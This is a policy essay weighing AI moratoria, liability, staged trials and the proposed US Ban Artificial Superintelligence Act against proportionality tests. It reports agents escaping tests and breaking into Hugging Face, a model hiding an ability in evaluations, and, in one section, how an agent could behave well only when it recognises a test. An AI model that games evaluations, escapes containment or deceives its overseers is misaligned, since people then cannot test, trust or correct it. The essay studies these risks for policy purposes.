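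Companies adopt a risky technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage it could do to others. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this, but a government may know too little to set them. Acemoglu and Lensman show that such a government can still improve on free adoption by prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. This is a moratorium rather than an outright ban, because every sector in their model eventually adopts the technology if no disaster happens.

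Acemoglu and Lensman's main result assumes that society learns at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) considers the opposite case, in which people discover AI's harms mainly by using it. Faster adoption can then be better, especially if people can reverse it, because it reveals problems sooner. Each assumption is plausible for some harms. Researchers can study whether an agent will attack a server without giving it to millions of people, but they may not learn how it affects schools until many people use it. Neither model is enough to determine how fast to adopt AI in general, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their results.

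### Testing, liability and approval

A government could also let developers decide and make them pay for any harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that full liability would lead developers to make the right choices, but limited liability would not. Suppose the developer of the hospital agent receives the whole gain of 100 but could pay at most 1,000 in damages before going bankrupt. The developer would profit on average from deploying the agent at any p below 10%, although society loses once p exceeds 2%. The paper proposed combining liability with mandatory testing. It found that requiring official approval alone was not enough, because developers would still design systems that were too risky.

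In a new version of the paper with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) add that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society. If the developer believes p is 0.5% and society believes it is 5%, the developer expects to pay 25 in damages and releases the agent, while society expects to lose 250. A tax set in advance could correct for this, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more pessimistic.

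Guerreiro and colleagues now recommend a two-stage procedure. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it requires a trial with a limited number of users, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of a developer running such a trial voluntarily.

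For the hospital agent, a trial could be better than waiting. Suppose the government allows the agent in 1% of hospitals, the trial shows whether it is dangerous, and gains and losses are proportional to the number of hospitals. If we ignore the delay for the other hospitals, the trial's expected value is 100 − 149p. The trial beats immediate deployment at any p above zero, and beats waiting if p is below about 20%.

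If one agent can cause the whole loss of 5,000 during the trial, the expected value falls to 100 − 5,099p, slightly worse than deploying everywhere at once. Restricting a trial to a few users therefore makes it safe only if doing so limits the harm. Agents like those that broke into Hugging Face would also need reliable isolation during a trial.

If nobody can reverse a release, the rule in the 2026 model simplifies to allowing only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. For the hospital agent, that means a ban above p = 2%. This is the clearest case for prohibition in these economic models, but it assumes that nothing can be learned before release. If safe research were possible, waiting could still be better. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge the results by the regulator's beliefs, so their procedure depends on the accuracy of those beliefs, and a regulator that greatly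 overestimates p will forbid useful systems.

A government that relies on the threat of damages may discourage safe products along with dangerous ones. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

### Precaution and general-purpose AI

Making a single decision about a general-purpose model may be a mistake, because the same model can draft letters, search for new medicines and attack computers. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that precaution suits such models badly. Precautionary rules for AI grew out of older "big data" systems, which work differently from generative models. The paper favors rules for specific applications, decided case by case, over general rules for the technology. It also warns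 that precaution can distort regulators' priorities, protect established companies and hold back innovation.

The worked example supports part of this argument. Suppose harmless uses produce 99 of the 100 in gains, and the only use that could cause the loss of 5,000 produces the remaining 1. Banning that use keeps a gain of 99 and avoids the danger, which is better than banning the whole model or delaying its release. A government that assigned one probability to the entire model would miss this option.

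But the ban on that use might not work. Like the EU AI Act's bans on particular purposes, it does not cover dangers nobody foresaw, and an agent might switch to the forbidden use on its own. Regulators who act case by case could then be too late to prevent irreversible harm.

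## Proposals to ban superintelligence, put to the proportionality test

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban a whole class of AI systems regardless of how people use them. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as theoretical, so there is no record of how it behaves.

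American courts do not apply a general proportionality test. They usually uphold economic regulation that has some rational connection to a legitimate aim, and they examine laws that restrict fundamental rights, such as free speech, much more strictly. The four steps can help assess how well the bill's restrictions fit the reasons for them, but they are not a way to predict how an American court would rule.

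### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the introduction to 3 September, but the press release Sanders's office issued that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

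The bill contains three restrictions:

| Restriction | What it covers | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | A change in the law |
| Ban on "precursor" traits | Any system with at least one of six listed traits | A change in the law, or presumably removal of the trait |
| Pause | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations | A new federal department has its full staff and has set clear rules |

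The permanent ban defines superintelligence in two ways (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). One is a system that thinks better than people "in most domains or tasks". The other is a system that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity, and then do it. An early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains. Under that definition, the ban would have included systems that were only as good as people.

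The ban on precursor traits covers much more. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The listed traits include the ability to automate AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, even for use inside the developer's own company.

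The pause would start at once. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to trigger testing and reporting, but the bill would require developers to stop until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready. After this moratorium, they would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release.

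The end of the pause depends on the regulator rather than the technology. The pause could end before people understood advanced AI any better, or continue after researchers had solved the main safety problems because the department still had vacancies. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who wanted faster development could fill them quickly and issue weak rules.

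People who recklessly violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which according to MeriTalk means forced dissolution. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the government could also seize assets tied to a violation, and the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet or disabled.

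The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law. Tom's Guide reports that it remains in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Pending bills lapse when the Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

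### Other proposed bans

In October 2025 a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. *Superintelligence ban* lists the entrepreneurs Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The proposed prohibition is a moratorium, because it could end without legislators having to conclude that imposing it was a mistake.

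The statement would require both public support and a scientific consensus that superintelligence is controllable before the ban is lifted. Scientists could reach that consensus while the public still did not want superintelligence, for example because people expected to lose their jobs. The ban would then continue even though it was no longer needed for safety. The statement also leaves open who decides whether a consensus exists, which a law based on it would have to settle.

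Bengio also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with the computer scientist Michael Cohen and others. They argue that developers should not build agents that plan over long periods if the agents are too capable to test safely. Their proposal applies proportional oversight, because it bans these agents on the grounds that no test can establish an upper limit on the harm they could cause.

The main definition in Sanders and Casar's bill depends instead on how well a system performs. It would ban a system that answered questions better than people in most fields, even if the system never acted on its own, which Cohen's proposal would not ban. Cohen's proposal would ban a long-term planner that excelled at computer security and persuasion but was poor at most other tasks. The bill's main definition would not cover that planner, though the bill's list of precursor traits might.

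### How an agent could make its own test useless

An agent may behave well only because it recognises a test. Cohen and his co-authors build on this problem, which also affects Osogami's limits on consecutive actions. Suppose an agent has a long-term goal that its developer would not approve of. If it knows it must pass a test before release, behaving well during the test helps it pursue that goal later. A safe agent also behaves well, so the tester cannot tell the two apart.

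The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Assume a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous, and that a safe agent passes the test 99% of the time:

- If a dangerous agent passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 2%.
- If a dangerous agent recognises the test and also passes 99% of the time, the probability is still 10% after a pass.

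Even if the tester tries to make the test indistinguishable from real use, a capable agent might notice that the money, servers and people in it are fake. If the tester provides real ones, a dangerous agent can do real damage. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that a safety test for sufficiently capable long-term planners is likely to be either uninformative or dangerous.

Unlike the tests in the argument, present tests have some use. OpenAI learned from an evaluation in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, though the break-in harmed Hugging Face. Astra is closer to the agents in the argument because it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected when testers told it to. But Astra was following an instruction to hide an ability, which is different from hiding a goal of its own.

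The untestability argument also applies only to tests of behaviour. Researchers might one day read an agent's plans from its internal activity, or prove that it cannot leave an isolated network. The argument therefore supports holding back such agents while behaviour is the main evidence, but not keeping them illegal if researchers find better evidence.

### The aim and the evidence for it

Preventing AI from killing people or overthrowing governments is a legitimate aim, but a court would still ask whether the danger was real enough to act on. The sponsors cite the 2026 intrusions, in which AI agents from several companies escaped their tests, and the use of AI to create new viruses. They also cite promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they could not make their systems safe, and say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

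Some of the support comes from employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. These statements are weaker evidence of danger than the server logs from an actual break-in.

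This evidence supports the pause better than the permanent ban. To justify the pause, the state needs to show only that developers cannot reliably control their most capable systems today, and the intrusions are direct evidence of that. The case for the permanent ban depends on how a system that does not exist would behave, and on the assumption that people will never learn to control it. Congress could reasonably conclude that superintelligence would be very dangerous if built with current methods, but nobody has good evidence about how dangerous it would be with the methods available in 2050.

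### Whether a ban works if other countries continue

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement because they fear China would build superintelligence first. President Donald Trump calls AI a race that one country will win, and told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

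Trump also says that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, an American pause is more effective, because American developers would otherwise be the first to build a dangerous system. Suppose they are a year ahead and foreign developers continue at the same speed:

| American restriction | Delay until anyone builds superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Six months |
| Three-year pause | One year |
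| Permanent ban | One year |

If other countries did not join, a permanent American ban would delay superintelligence no longer than a pause lasting as long as the American lead. It would also ensure that the first superintelligence was built abroad. The actual delay could be longer if foreign developers depend on American models and chips, or shorter if American researchers move abroad.

Sanders and Casar anticipate this problem. Their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss a ban with China's president, Xi Jinping. An American law might make an agreement more likely, because a government that asks others to stop is more credible if it has already stopped. But a rival might prefer to catch up before negotiating.

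The suitability step requires only that a measure may help, so both the pause and the ban pass. The pause passes more easily because it depends on other countries for less time. But it has a domestic loophole, because developers could keep each training run just below 10²⁵ operations and improve the resulting models with more reasoning time or better tools.

### Licences, access limits and a pause alone

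The sponsors would first have to compare the pause with milder laws that Congress could pass. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Republican Senator Josh Hawley, would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy an advanced system without complying, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

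Congress could also let developers set their own rules, but that would be less effective than a pause. Casar says that letting companies make commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Hawley's bill is a more serious alternative because it relies on the Department of Energy, which could start sooner than a new department. But the bill mainly controls deployment, and a rule on deployment alone would not prevent accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before release. A pause on training could prevent them.

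Congress could also do this with a narrower pause that let companies continue training on isolated networks and stopped only the work in which agents have internet access or tools that could reach other people's machines. That would burden developers less. The state could reply that agents have escaped isolated environments and that nobody can yet certify which networks are secure. The challenger has to show that a milder measure would work, so the full pause would probably pass this step until someone could certify which networks are secure.

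Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. This pause would target the danger less precisely than a threshold for training, because companies could still train dangerous models in existing data centres, while a hospital that needed more ordinary computing might have to wait.

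The permanent ban is harder to justify under the necessity test because the bill also contains a milder measure. Once the department exists, no company could release an advanced system without its approval. The department could refuse every superintelligent system until someone showed that people could control it, as the Kalkar judgment requires when a necessary precaution does not yet exist. These refusals would protect people as well as the ban does in the meantime, and the department could later approve a safe system.

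Supporters of a permanent ban can answer that department officials may approve a dangerous agent in good faith because it passed the tests, or give in to a president who wants to win a race. A permanent ban would leave the decision to Congress. This is a good reason to prevent the department from approving superintelligence on its own, but the ban need not be permanent. Congress could prohibit superintelligence until it votes to accept specific evidence that it can be controlled, and review the prohibition every few years.

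Limits on access, like those OpenAI put on Astra's cybersecurity functions, are less useful for a superintelligent agent, because it might pursue a harmful goal no matter who uses it.

### Traits that present systems already have

Critics object that the bill would ban existing systems because of what later ones might do. According to Reason, the sponsors' press release supports this objection. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the release, which states that AI models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits, so by the sponsors' description, the bill would prohibit some existing models.

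METR's November estimate attributed most of the faster improvement in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research. Reason notes that people could argue about whether this "greatly" accelerates AI research, but the bill also prohibits the capacity to automate that research. Tom's Guide reads the bill more narrowly, saying it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

What a ban would cover depends on how officials and courts interpret the traits. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a literal ban on the ability to deceive humans would cover software that helps people write detective stories. A narrower rule could prohibit systems that deceive their own operators to avoid oversight. Few people would object to it, and testers could look for violations.

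The listed traits also differ in why they are dangerous. An agent that can break into a hospital's computers is a threat even if superintelligence never exists, so the objection about future dangers fails for hacking and for help with weapons. It holds for a system that merely speeds up AI research, because the harm depends on faster research leading to superintelligence and then to a loss of control. The phrase "could lead to" does not require evidence for any of these steps, but under the standard of the Pfizer case, the state would need data connecting the trait with the harm.

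Supporters can reply that the last step of this chain is the worst place to intervene, because if AI systems improve their successors quickly, a law that applies only once superintelligence exists may take effect too late. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar considers the restriction on such self-improvement critical. This argument supports intervening early, but an early restriction can limit how AI research is done rather than ban every model that could contribute to it.

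The main definition of superintelligence is also open to interpretation. Suppose a system beats the average adult in 70 of 100 cognitive tasks, but beats the best human expert in only 20. It exceeds human performance "in most domains or tasks" if the standard is the average adult, but not if it is the best expert. Replacing 30 of the tasks could also change the result. A statute could avoid much of this ambiguity by specifying the tasks and the people for comparison, but developers might then train a system to fail a few of the tasks.

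Vague definitions matter more when the penalty is 20 years in prison. American prosecutors have to prove each element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, including that the system had the prohibited ability. If experts disagree about whether a system is superintelligent, a conviction may be impossible. The ban would then be least effective in the uncertain cases its supporters want it to cover. The approval requirement would have to cover those cases, because under it the developer has to provide the evidence.

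The rule on recklessness might also lead some developers to test less or write less down. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that wrote, as OpenAI did about Astra, that it could not rule out a dangerous ability would have documented that it knew of the risk. Congress could reduce this incentive by requiring the tests and protecting companies that promptly report a bad result and stop.

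### Weighing the bill against an uncertain catastrophe

The pause interferes with developers' freedom for a limited time. They would lose income but could keep working on smaller systems, and Casar stresses that the bill does not pause all AI. If the interference is moderate and a serious danger is plausible, Alexy's formula gives a tie, and the legislature may decide. If the department takes many years to become ready, the interference would become serious, and the pause would fail the test unless the evidence of danger had grown stronger. A fixed end date with the option of renewal would solve this problem.

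The permanent ban needs a premise that is harder to support, namely that superintelligence will stay too dangerous whatever safety methods people invent. This is perhaps not evidently false, but present evidence cannot make it much more reliable than that. The severity of the ban depends on whether companies may keep the systems they already have:

| Restriction | Interference | Danger | Reliability | Result with equal weights | Result if life counts twice as much |
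|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of limited length | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1: a tie | 1/2: justified |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence only | 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 2: fails | 1: a tie |
| Permanent ban that also removes present systems | 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 4: fails | 2: fails |

Supporters would dispute the low score for reliability. A later Congress can repeal even a "permanent" ban, so today's legislators do not have to predict what researchers will know in 2050. A mistaken ban would delay the benefits of superintelligence, but extinction would be irreversible. On this view, the relevant premise is that superintelligence is too dangerous now. With a reliability of 1/2, the ban on superintelligence alone scores the same as the pause.

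This is a strong reply to anyone who wants no ban at all. But it depends on Congress reconsidering the ban when knowledge improves, which the bill does not require. Repeal would need a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature, and legislators may avoid the subject even if the evidence changes. Waiting is valuable because people can use what they learn, so a moratorium with regular reviews would keep most of the protection and make mistakes more likely to be corrected.

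The new department's power also matters to proportionality. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a critical commentary written before the bill's introduction, warns that the department could become politicised, since it would decide which advanced systems may proceed and which abilities developers must remove. The commentary also cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, but concedes that these do not prove an AI regulator would fail. Sanders answers that a few company heads now make the same decisions without any public mandate. The bill's scientific advisory board could make political interference more visible but could not stop it.

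Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar himself is considering a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he said this "skinny bill" might get some Republican support in the new Congress.

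The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it. A new bill would have to distinguish an AI system that writes code for human researchers from one that chooses the experiments, runs them and trains its successor without anyone's approval. Congress could base that distinction on autonomy by requiring a person to approve each new training run and each change to the model's goals. Developers could then keep using AI in research, and a prosecutor would only have to show that nobody had approved the run or change.
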